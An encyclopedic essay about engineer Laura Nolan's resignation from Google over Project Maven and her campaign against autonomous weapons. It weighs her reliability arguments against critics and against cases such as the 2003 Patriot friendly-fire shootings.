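# Laura Nolan's campaign against autonomous weapons

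## Project Maven and why Nolan left Google

Laura Nolan is an Irish software engineer who resigned from Google in June 2018 over the company's work for the US military and has since campaigned for an international treaty on autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without a further human decision. It does not have to use artificial intelligence (AI). Nolan told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that even the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radar transmitters, does not really use AI, and she agreed with the committee's chair that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous without using AI.

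Nolan is a site reliability engineer, a software engineer who keeps large computer systems running and studies how they fail. When she introduced herself to the Lords committee, she had been writing code for 25 years. She had degrees in computer science and artificial intelligence, had studied ethics and strategic studies at master's level, and was studying safety science. She said she had built many systems she would call autonomous, but no weapons.

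Nolan volunteers with Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013 to seek a treaty on autonomous weapons. It does much of its lobbying around the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum in Geneva where states discuss them and decide by consensus.

Project Maven, which brought Nolan to the subject of autonomous weapons, is a Pentagon programme begun in April 2017 to apply machine learning to military data, starting with drone video. Google worked on computer vision software to detect and identify objects in the footage. According to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018), the Pentagon expected this to free human analysts for other tasks. Google held the contract through an intermediary, the Virginia company ECS Federal, and The Intercept (2018) described this arrangement as an attempt to conceal the contract. Most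 Google employees outside the cloud division learned of the work only in February 2018, about five months after the company had signed.

### Her account

Nolan learned about Project Maven earlier than most, and described this most fully in an interview with Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022). In late 2017 she was technical lead of a team responsible for part of Google's cloud infrastructure. On a visit to San Francisco, she had a half-hour meeting with another technical lead, who told her that a very big project was coming and that her team would have to be involved. The project was to build air-gapped data centres, whose computers are physically separated from all other networks, so that Google could process classified information. Nolan thought this would be complex and expensive, and when she asked why Google wanted it, she was told it was for Project Maven.

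Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) independently supports much of this. It drew on four current and former employees, who said that a group of influential engineers in the cloud division had refused to build the air gap earlier that year. Colleagues called them the "Group of Nine". One source reported that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, then said the company would postpone the feature; another said only that the engineers had got its scope reduced. The sources would not name the nine, and Nolan does not claim in the Mozilla interview to have been one of them.

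Nolan's colleague said the air gap was for Maven, while Bloomberg News tied it to military contracts that Google still hoped to win. Both could be true, since cloud staff had reportedly said internally that Maven was speeding up the security authorisations Google needed for other government work. It seems likely that Maven prompted the air gap and that Google also wanted the data centres for other government projects.

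Nolan took her objections to "pretty much every senior person I could", as she told Mozilla. Other employees also objected. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones had drawn attention to Maven in an internal blog post, according to an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, and Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, did much of the organising. In a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, employees wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They wanted Google to cancel Maven and, as Fortune (2018) reported, to adopt and enforce a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Nolan signed the letter, as did about 4,000 others, roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff. By mid-May about a dozen employees were reportedly resigning, and more than 1,000 academics supported the protest with their own petition.

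Nolan believed the executives resisted because Google was also pursuing a bigger contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud computing deal worth about $10 billion. She called it "the prize that the executives were looking at" and added that executives are not neutral because they receive much of their pay in stock. She presents this as an inference about their motives, and reporting from the time is consistent with it. Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, had made government contracts central to her strategy, and without an air gap the company might have struggled to win parts of JEDI. Greene had told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million. After reports that Google expected $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million, she conceded in an internal email that her figure had been wrong.

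Nolan says Google was helping the Pentagon automate surveillance, with software meant to track every individual in an area in close to real time. She says there was talk of an interface in which a user could click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' dealings with other people. She connects this to *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report on a part of Pakistan where people under drone surveillance had become afraid to attend funerals or send their children to school.

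On 1 June 2018 a Google executive reportedly told employees that the company would not seek to extend its Maven work. On 7 June Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies that "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", along with surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The principles still allowed Google to keep working with militaries in other ways.

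Many of Maven's critics took this as a victory. Mary Wareham, then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the pledge. For Nolan it was the last straw. She argued that the weapons clause covered only "the tip of the spear", since a great deal of surveillance and analysis goes into each strike, and that was the part that interested Google. She also objected that the surveillance clause relied on international norms that no treaty sets. In her view, the norms are whatever the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) choose to do. She concluded that Google was still willing to do this kind of work, and that she could speak about it more freely from outside.

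Google had already said that it would let the Maven contract run out when it published the principles. "Resigned over Project Maven" is a fair short description, but Nolan finally decided to leave because of the principles, which were supposed to settle the matter.

### What she was in a position to know

Nolan led a team that would have had to help build the infrastructure Google planned for classified work, and she took part in the argument inside the company. This makes her a good witness to both, and her account of them agrees with what other employees told reporters in 2018, years before she gave the Mozilla interview.

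Nolan is a weaker witness on what Maven's software did, because she did not build the video recognition. She said people "were talking about building" the interface with the clickable house, and public descriptions of Google's task are narrower, covering only finding and labelling people and objects in video. Turning those labels into a record of who visits whom would take further steps, and her account does not establish that Google took them. Evidence of what Maven did in use has to come from elsewhere, such as a later study of civilian harm under the programme.

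Maven's output went to human analysts, and people decided whether to strike, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The Guardian's *Ex-Google worker fears 'killer robots' could cause mass atrocities* (2019) noted that there was no suggestion of Google developing such weapons. But a fully autonomous drone would need software that can pick out a person or a vehicle in drone footage, which is why Castelino wrote that Google's work could help set the stage for one. Nolan's experience explains how she came to the subject, but it is not evidence that autonomous weapons fail, and her case for that has to rest on her engineering expertise.

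Press accounts have often described Nolan as more involved in Project Maven than she does. The Guardian reported that Google "recruited" her to work on Maven and that she resigned in protest at being sent to do so. The summary of a BBC interview, *Artificial intelligence: Machines given power to kill?*, says she resigned when she discovered that the project she was working on was for the US military. However, she told the Lords that she "was asked to participate", and in the Mozilla interview she says she learned the purpose of the data centres at the same meeting where she first heard of them. She then stayed at Google for about half a year and argued about the project. She doesn't describe doing any Maven work in either account.

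Nolan felt implicated because Google's products share storage systems, databases and hardware, so an engineer who keeps those running supports all of the products. In October 2018 she told the New York Times, in a report that an Oregon newspaper carried as *In tech, workers fight for transparency*, that most Google engineers would find it very hard to be sure their work did not contribute to such projects. If the organisation was doing something she found unacceptable, she said, "then I was contributing to it". She was making a moral claim about complicity, but some headlines presented it as a description of her job.

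Sources disagree about how long Nolan worked at Google. The Guardian reports four years before Maven, which would make about five in all, while Mozilla's introduction to the interview gives nine. Neither gives a starting date, but the difference does not affect her argument. One campaign page can be read as calling her a founding member of Stop Killer Robots, which launched five years before she left Google. Nolan says the campaign contacted her after she had spoken to the New York Times and asked whether she would speak at the United Nations. She did found TechWontBuildIt Dublin, an organisation for technology workers, in 2018, according to the biography *Laura Nolan* on the site of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert group to which she belongs.

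### Google's principles after 2018

Nolan distrusted the principles because she thought Google wanted to keep doing military work. Google's conduct in the eight years since is a rough test of whether she was right.

Google let the Maven contract expire in 2019, as promised. That November, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the company had Pentagon contracts for cybersecurity, business automation and deepfake detection and was looking for more, though not for work directly on weapons, according to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019). In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, as The Next Web recounts. On 4 February 2025 it removed its weapons and surveillance pledges. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, gave their reasons in a blog post quoted in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not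 to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). They said that there is a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Five months later Kelly (2025), a Google vice president, announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

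An amendment to Google's existing contract set off the new resignations. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that it was signed at 4 p.m. on Monday, 27 April 2026. The same day, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. On 1 May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed Google among eight companies whose AI the Pentagon would use on classified networks.

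The full text of Google's agreement is not public. The Pentagon had given Congress almost no detail by July, as Warren (2026), a US senator, complained in a letter to the defence secretary. In September Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published papers from the 2025 contracts but was still waiting for Google's classified terms. What is known comes from press reports, which agree on the main points:

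- The Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).
- Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, a concession that OpenAI says it did not make, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported.
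- The agreement includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Legal experts told the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

Google's spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company was proud to support national security in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity and fleet maintenance, and that giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was "a responsible approach". Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk when it refused them.

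Nolan alleged in 2018 that Google was still willing to do this sort of work, and she was right. Google has since removed the surveillance clause she thought empty. The weapons pledge is harder to judge, because it stood for more than six years and its removal in 2025 does not show that it was insincere when Pichai wrote it. Even after removing it, Google held back from some weapons work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. But the pledge was voluntary, so Google was free to drop it at any time.

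Several people have since left over the deal. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had done so by June. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had drafted a framework of red lines and oversight for government AI contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on 15 July, that the framework went unevaluated. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had joined to work on routing power through electrical grids, stopped working the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She also objected to Google's contract with Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, left the same month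 and told the BBC that Google's oversight of military uses was not meaningful or sufficient. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and principles and gives staff channels for raising concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

These departures have not influenced the company as the 2018 protest did. Laura Nolan gave some reasons in a May 2026 interview with Beatrice Nolan. She said layoffs have weakened tech workers, who were never well organised because the industry had treated them well. She also said Google responded to Maven by shutting down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so "it is harder to organize internally now."

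## Her engineering argument that autonomous weapons cannot be made reliable

Nolan, in *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*, an essay of August 2019, left the ethical and legal objections to others and argued as a software engineer. She took the argument further in June 2023, in her evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee. She did not number its steps, but they amount to this:

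1. A program can be in more states than anyone can test, so some bugs survive testing.
2. War differs from the conditions in which engineers test a weapon.
3. Enemies will try to deceive the weapon's sensors and hack its software.
4. The weapon does not know the wider context in which it is operating.
5. Therefore the commander who launches it cannot foresee what it will do.

The essay concludes that nobody can build a safe, error-free, unhackable robot that works predictably "in most or all situations". Hardly any weapon would meet that standard. To count against autonomous weapons in particular, the argument has to show that they fail more often than other weapons, or that their failures are worse.

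### Too many states to test

A program's state is the values of all its variables at one moment. State and input together determine what the program does next, so the same input can have different results at different times, and a bug may appear only with one rare combination of values. Engineers usually start their tests from a freshly launched program, whose state they know. Nolan argues that these tests do not reveal all the ways the program can behave later.

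Suppose that every variable is a simple yes or no. One variable gives two states, two give four, and n variables give 2ⁿ. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take:

| Yes/no variables | States | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | about 1.15 quintillion | 36,500 years |

Modern computers commonly store a single whole number as 64 yes/no digits, so one ordinary variable already goes beyond the bottom row.

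Military engineers accept part of Nolan's argument. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for a Washington think tank, quotes the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, which had found "too many possible states and combination of states" to test each one.

But a large number of states does not by itself show that a system can't be made reliable. The software in an airliner also has far more states than anyone could test, yet regulators certify it and crashes are rare. Engineers can manage this because most differences between states don't matter. A program that handles an altitude of 10,001 feet correctly will almost certainly handle 10,002, so engineers test typical values and the boundaries where behaviour changes.

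Careful work also removes most bugs. Scharre gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. NASA removed practically all the errors from the space shuttle's 500,000 lines, but its process was too laborious for much larger programs. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even 0.1 errors per thousand would leave about 2,000 errors. Some would be harmless, but others might resemble the one that shut down the onboard computers of eight F-22 fighters when they first crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed how crossing the line would affect the software, even though the line itself was well known.

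Formal verification addresses the number of states more directly. Engineers define a property mathematically and prove that it holds in every state the program can reach, without testing each one. They could prove, for instance, that a weapon never fires when its position reading is outside a given area, though it could still fire outside that area if an enemy falsified the reading. They could not prove that it never fires at a civilian, because nobody can define a civilian in terms of pixels.

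Nolan acknowledged in the essay that engineers have methods for building safety-critical software, but she thought that research on safety-critical *autonomous* systems was in its infancy and that the problem might be unsolvable. Her case therefore rests on more than the state count. The count means that some unknown errors will remain, and how much they matter depends on where a military uses the weapon and who is trying to exploit them.

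### Conditions nobody has tested

Nolan told The Guardian in 2019 that the only real way to test an autonomous weapon is to deploy it in a combat zone. Unlike airliners, which fly in conditions their designers know well, it might meet unexpected radar signals, weather its programmers had not considered, or armed men who look like insurgents but are out hunting for food. She later told the Lords committee that building such weapons would require combat data, and that combat datasets "do not really exist".

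"Only" is too strong, because militaries also have test ranges and simulators. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, describe an F-35 simulator that lets testers evaluate combat scenarios too dangerous or expensive to stage on an open range. However, they say that it was hard to build one decision-makers could trust, and that simulation cannot fully replace real trials. They support the Pentagon's move towards weapons that it can reprogram in days or weeks, but their main warning is that it can field these weapons faster than it can test them. Every update can introduce bugs, and after enough updates the weapon in use differs substantially from the version that passed the tests.

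Engineers try to deal with unfamiliar conditions by defining an operational design domain, the range of conditions they built a system for. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) calls validating these domains "very challenging and an open research question", so this premise of Nolan's argument still holds.

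Nathan Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, thinks that critics who call these weapons unreliable are asking the wrong question, because a weapon is reliable only for a particular task in the hands of a particular user. A rifle that works in a forest may jam in a desert, where a marine who keeps clearing out the sand will have less trouble than a novice. A missile that homes in on radio emissions cannot distinguish a civilian transmitter from a military one, but it fails predictably, so Wood blames the user if someone fires it where both are present. He also denies that an opaque system has to be unreliable, since soldiers rely on combat dogs, which are opaque too. He would arguably accept a fully autonomous weapon clearing an enemy trench, provided its users confined it to the trench and to a short period.

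The best reply is that the marine is holding the rifle when it jams, whereas the users of a roaming weapon must judge the conditions before launch, without knowing which conditions it will meet. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has picked. The Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operator knows only roughly where radars may be. A skilled user can do much more to make the HARM reliable than the Harpy.

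I think Wood defeats the general claim that autonomous weapons cannot be reliable.

Nolan's conclusion still holds under his test for a weapon that hunts for people over a large area with civilians in it, because no user could match the weapon to conditions there. Her 2023 evidence is closer to Wood's position than her essay is. She told the Lords committee that limits on time, space and target profiles (the patterns of sensor data that trigger a strike) are extremely important, and that militaries should use autonomy only where they have no alternative and can manage the risks.

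### Deception and hacking

The comparison with airliners is weakest when an enemy is involved. As Scharre points out, everyone who runs a spacecraft or a nuclear power station wants it to work safely, while a weapon has an enemy who wants it to fail. A bug that appears in one state out of a trillion hardly matters if states come up at random, but it matters a great deal if somebody is looking for it and can bring that state about.

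Nolan wrote that every computing system ever built can be hacked, and that attackers have got into drones and even computers with no internet connection. Because nobody directly controls an autonomous weapon, attackers might change its behaviour without anyone noticing at first. They may not need to break in, since they can send it false data or find patterns in its behaviour and exploit them.

Adversaries can also exploit weaknesses in image recognition. Scharre describes a 2015 study that gave neural networks pictures that people see as static or wavy lines. The networks identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. People have trouble predicting these mistakes because they would not make them themselves. Larwood and colleagues note that this weakness may be inevitable in modern AI systems.

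Decoys and camouflage fool people too. A remotely piloted drone also depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam or hijack, and a fully autonomous drone can operate without one, so autonomy removes one line of attack. The stronger argument for Nolan's side is that an autonomous weapon lacks the common sense that may well lead a soldier to dismiss a radio order to attack friendly forces as a trick. A trick that works on one copy of the weapon will also probably work on the others.

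### Missing context

Nolan told the Lords committee that people adapt to their context without a script, whereas even the most advanced AI systems of the time needed one. Machine learning typically did the sensing, and programmers had to specify what should happen next.

She illustrated this with a story from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two navy pilots were moving aircraft to another base and held an exercise on the way. One selected a dummy missile and fired. A simple automatic system on the aircraft detected that the firing tube was blocked and switched to another, which held a live missile. Switching tubes would have been useful in combat, but the system had no information that this was training, so it did something dangerous without any AI or software bug.

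Engineers could add a training switch, but each such fix covers only a situation somebody has thought of. Some distinctions may not appear in the sensor data. Nolan asked The Guardian how a machine could tell an 18-year-old combatant from an 18-year-old hunting rabbits. A person watching the same video might not know either, but could wait or ask someone who knows the area.

Nolan's remark about scripts is out of date, because AI models now plan and adapt without them. Schmidt and colleagues describe military systems that generate operational plans and recommend tactics. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that the US used Anthropic's Claude model in the Iran war through the Maven Smart System. ARI considers the spread of modern AI into a wider range of military settings a more urgent problem than autonomy itself. A modern AI model could take into account that a flight is a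 training flight, if given that information. But this does not make a weapon's behavior easier to predict. Engineers can at least read the rules of a scripted weapon, so the progress that weakens Nolan's fourth premise may strengthen her conclusion.

Her 2019 claim that research on explainable AI had "yet to yield any real progress" is also out of date. Language models can now write out reasoning that people can follow, and researchers can partly trace what happens inside them. However, the written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and Larwood and colleagues found in 2025 that poor understanding of how AI fails was still holding back its use in high-stakes systems.

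### What a commander can foresee

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires commanders to limit harm to civilians. Nolan drew two conclusions about this law from her engineering argument.

Under Article 4 of draft articles that the UK had backed at the UN, a commander was expected to anticipate the damage from an attack and judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Nolan said this was extremely difficult for someone who could not choose the exact target, time and place. She added that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when many parts with their own states interact. She cited the friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot missile system.

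One objection is that commanders never have perfect foresight. An artillery officer does not know exactly where each shell will land, but knows the area and roughly what is in it. The tighter the limits on an autonomous weapon, the closer its commander comes to knowing as much as the artillery officer. The operator of a HARM can consider whether a particular radar stands in a city, while the operator of a Harpy can only judge whether to attack radars in that area in general. Nolan's argument is therefore strong against weapons with a long range and a long search time, but much weaker against tightly confined ones.

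States have since discussed foreseeability in their negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) supports draft text that would prohibit using a weapon where its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. At a 2026 UN session, Singapore's delegate noted that several countries were still asking how predictable and reliable a weapon would have to be.

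Nolan's second conclusion was about proportionality, the rule that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage a commander anticipates. When Lord Browne asked whether algorithms could make this judgement, she answered that it was "absolutely impossible" for a weapon in the field to do so, because the military value of a strike depends on the wider strategy, which the commander knows but the weapon's cameras cannot show.

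She is right about a weapon with no outside information. But a commander could send a networked weapon a value for each target and update the values as the battle changed. The weapon would then need to estimate only the harm to civilians, and could call off the attack if that harm was too high.

One good reply is that militaries want autonomy partly for places where the enemy jams communications, and there the value a commander sets for a target would soon go out of date. A bridge, for example, may matter much less once a tank column has crossed it. Another good reply is that the commander who sets the value has already made part of the judgement, without knowing how many civilians will be nearby. This is close to an ordinary human decision if the commander sets the value for one known target shortly before the strike, but Nolan's objection applies again if the value covers a whole class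 of targets over several days.

### Large numbers and shared software

Nolan told The Guardian that "the likelihood of a disaster is in proportion to how many" of these machines are in one area. For illustration, if each weapon had a 0.1% chance of making a serious error on a mission and errors were independent, the chance of at least one serious error among 1,000 weapons would be about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000).

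With 100 weapons, the chance of at least one error is 9.5%. With 1,000, it is less than seven times as high, though the average number of errors rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.

Weapons of the same type run the same software, so their errors would not be independent. In the extreme case, the fleet has a single hidden flaw, and there is a 0.1% chance that the conditions that trigger it arise for every weapon at once. The chance of any error is then 0.1%, rather than the 63% for independent errors, but if one occurs, all 1,000 weapons fail together. The average is one error per mission in both cases. Shared software makes accidents rarer but much larger. A real fleet would fall between these extremes, because its weapons would not all meet the same conditions.

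An enemy who discovers the flaw can also create the conditions on purpose, and then the 0.1% no longer applies. Engineers who discover it first can repair every copy, but Schmidt and colleagues warn that one bad update could cause failures to cascade.

A broader objection is that people make errors too. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller defends autonomous weapons by comparing them with humans, without assuming that they will reach some fixed and perhaps impossible level of compliance with the law. If 1,000 soldiers each had a 0.2% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error would be 86%, which is worse than the weapons' 63%.

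Scharre makes the good point that thousands of identical weapons might all make exactly the same mistake, which thousands of people are very unlikely to do. So a weapon could have a better average record than a soldier and still carry a greater risk of catastrophe.

### The flash war scenario

Nolan also warned The Guardian that autonomous weapons "could accidentally start a flash war". She did not explain in that interview how this could happen, but the term recalls the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes. According to the first official report, which other researchers dispute, an automated program sold a large holding unusually fast, and high-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another.

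In a military version, two hostile states might patrol a border with armed autonomous drones. One drone mistakes a radar signal for an attack and fires. The other side's drones return fire, as programmed. The first side's remaining drones now detect a real attack and respond. Only the first shot was an error, and the commanders learn of it after the exchange has begun. Scharre notes that stock exchanges have since added circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, but that nobody can call a halt in a war.

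Drones are slower than trades, however. They have to fly to their targets and they run out of ammunition, which gives people some time to step in. Governments can also decide that a border clash is not a war, but they might have to do so quickly and without trusting the other side's explanation. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Scharre doubts that Soviet leaders would have believed an American denial.

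Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) describe a slower route to war that requires no software error. If machines replace soldiers, an attacking state loses fewer lives and less political support, so small conflicts between equal powers become more likely, and some of them may escalate. This seems more plausible than Nolan's flash war, which could happen only if rival states let their weapons return fire without human approval.

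## What accidents, experiments and recent wars show about her claims

In her evidence to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, Nolan supported her argument about unpredictable software by citing "the well-known Patriot friendly-fire incidents from the Gulf War". Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its missiles killed three allied airmen in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. Some people call that invasion the second Gulf War, so Nolan may have been using the name loosely. If she meant the 1991 war, she was wrong. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, recalls only anecdotal close calls from that war.

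The 1991 war did produce a different Patriot accident, which fits her argument about untestable states fairly well. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes how the longer Patriot's software ran, the less precisely it tracked missiles. In the last days of the war, a battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a US barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A test on a freshly started computer would not have revealed the problem. But specialists already knew about it and had written a fix, which they gave low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without a reboot.

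### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so this mode fits the definition of an autonomous weapon even with a crew at the controls.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

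The British inquiry found many causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded a further set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.
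- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace.
- The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had not taught them to recognise false alarms.

The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a cause, but people fired the missile, and "autonomous" here means only that the battery was cut off from its headquarters.

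A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* dates the incident to 24 March, while Ding's account implies the 25th.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By then commanders had started keeping their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to detect, the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

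The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to US Central Command's official summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. This and Hawley's account may describe the same order, since he says that bringing the launchers to ready amounted to an order to fire. If he is right about what the officer intended, nobody decided to shoot, and a precaution adopted after the Tornado accident helped cause this one.

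Central Command also found that matching reports from two batteries had made everyone more confident that the missile was real. But Ding explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft, so the second battery was a poor check on the first. The F/A-18 incident is Nolan's best case because several parts interacted in a way their users had not foreseen. The Tornado incident supports her less directly, since its causes were mostly ordinary faults and a crew made the decision.

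How bad was Patriot's record overall? The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth, and none of the nine caused any damage or deaths. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes 11 engagements, of which 18% were friendly fire, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. (Ding arrives at 25% by including the F-16, at which no Patriot fired.)

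Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only one in every 20,500. The two figures are compatible because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. To keep friendly fire to 1% of engagements, Patriot would have had to shoot down no more than about one sortie in 450,000. The same arithmetic applies to any weapon that searches for a few combatants among many civilians, and I think it supports Nolan more strongly than the accidents do.

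The board recommended giving operators more control, but accepted that a heavy missile attack would need a largely automatic system. Nolan warned the Lords against drawing too many lessons from missile defence, whose operators "have perfect context and can look out the window". The crew that fired on the Tornado had neither advantage. It was the middle of the night, the aircraft was at nearly 18,000 feet, and the crew's link to headquarters ran through another battery. Nolan's contrast between defensive and roaming weapons is too sharp, although a commander far from a roaming weapon could well know even less.

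Her other example, Nancy Leveson's story of an aircraft that automatically switched to a live missile during training, is weaker evidence. Nolan was retelling something she had heard Leveson say, and she gave the committee no date, place or type of aircraft. The weapon was also not autonomous, since the pilot decided to fire and the automatic system changed only which missile left the aircraft. Readers also cannot tell from the story how often such incidents happen.

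### Would better procurement have prevented the accidents?

Ding blames much of the trouble on the way the US military buys software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, a contractor writes a specification, then designs and builds the system. Soldiers try it only near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. He argues that this leaves confusing displays and known faults in place.

The Patriot missile system fits his account. Its identification system had performed badly in exercises. Testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in the operators' training.

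His other cases do not involve autonomous weapons. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare successive readings during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that did. He recalled that the navy discussed the software specification with the contractor at a single meeting of a few hours.

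In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The backup mode of its navigation system let several stations take over the steering, which confused the crew. The navy surveyed its crews about touch-screen controls only after the accident, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical ones.

Ding contrasts these cases with the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The US Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its software unit, whose engineers worked closely with the people using it. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the engineers fixed it within 12 hours. This evidence is encouraging but modest because, as Ding acknowledges, it was one mission, and a failure would have had milder consequences than in his other cases. He also doubts that continuous updating suits systems such as nuclear command and control.

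Better procurement would address part of Nolan's case. It would catch faults that users already know about, and the Patriot record shows that such faults can kill. It would help less with the ghost tracks, which Ding agrees would have been hard to discover during development. Much of his remedy is better displays for operators, which would not help when an operator can no longer see or stop the weapon.

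Nolan's opponents can also cite the Vincennes, because the computer had the right altitude and the crew got it wrong. But the system may have contributed to the crew's mistakes. In one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and its old number went to a navy aircraft that was landing. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received data on the wrong plane.

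### People as supervisors

Nolan told the Lords that people are "extremely poor supervisors of machine activity", especially when the machine is nearly always right, because watching it is boring. Hawley reached the same view through Patriot. After the 2003 shootings, the general commanding the army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned the army about this in 1992. He now thinks that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

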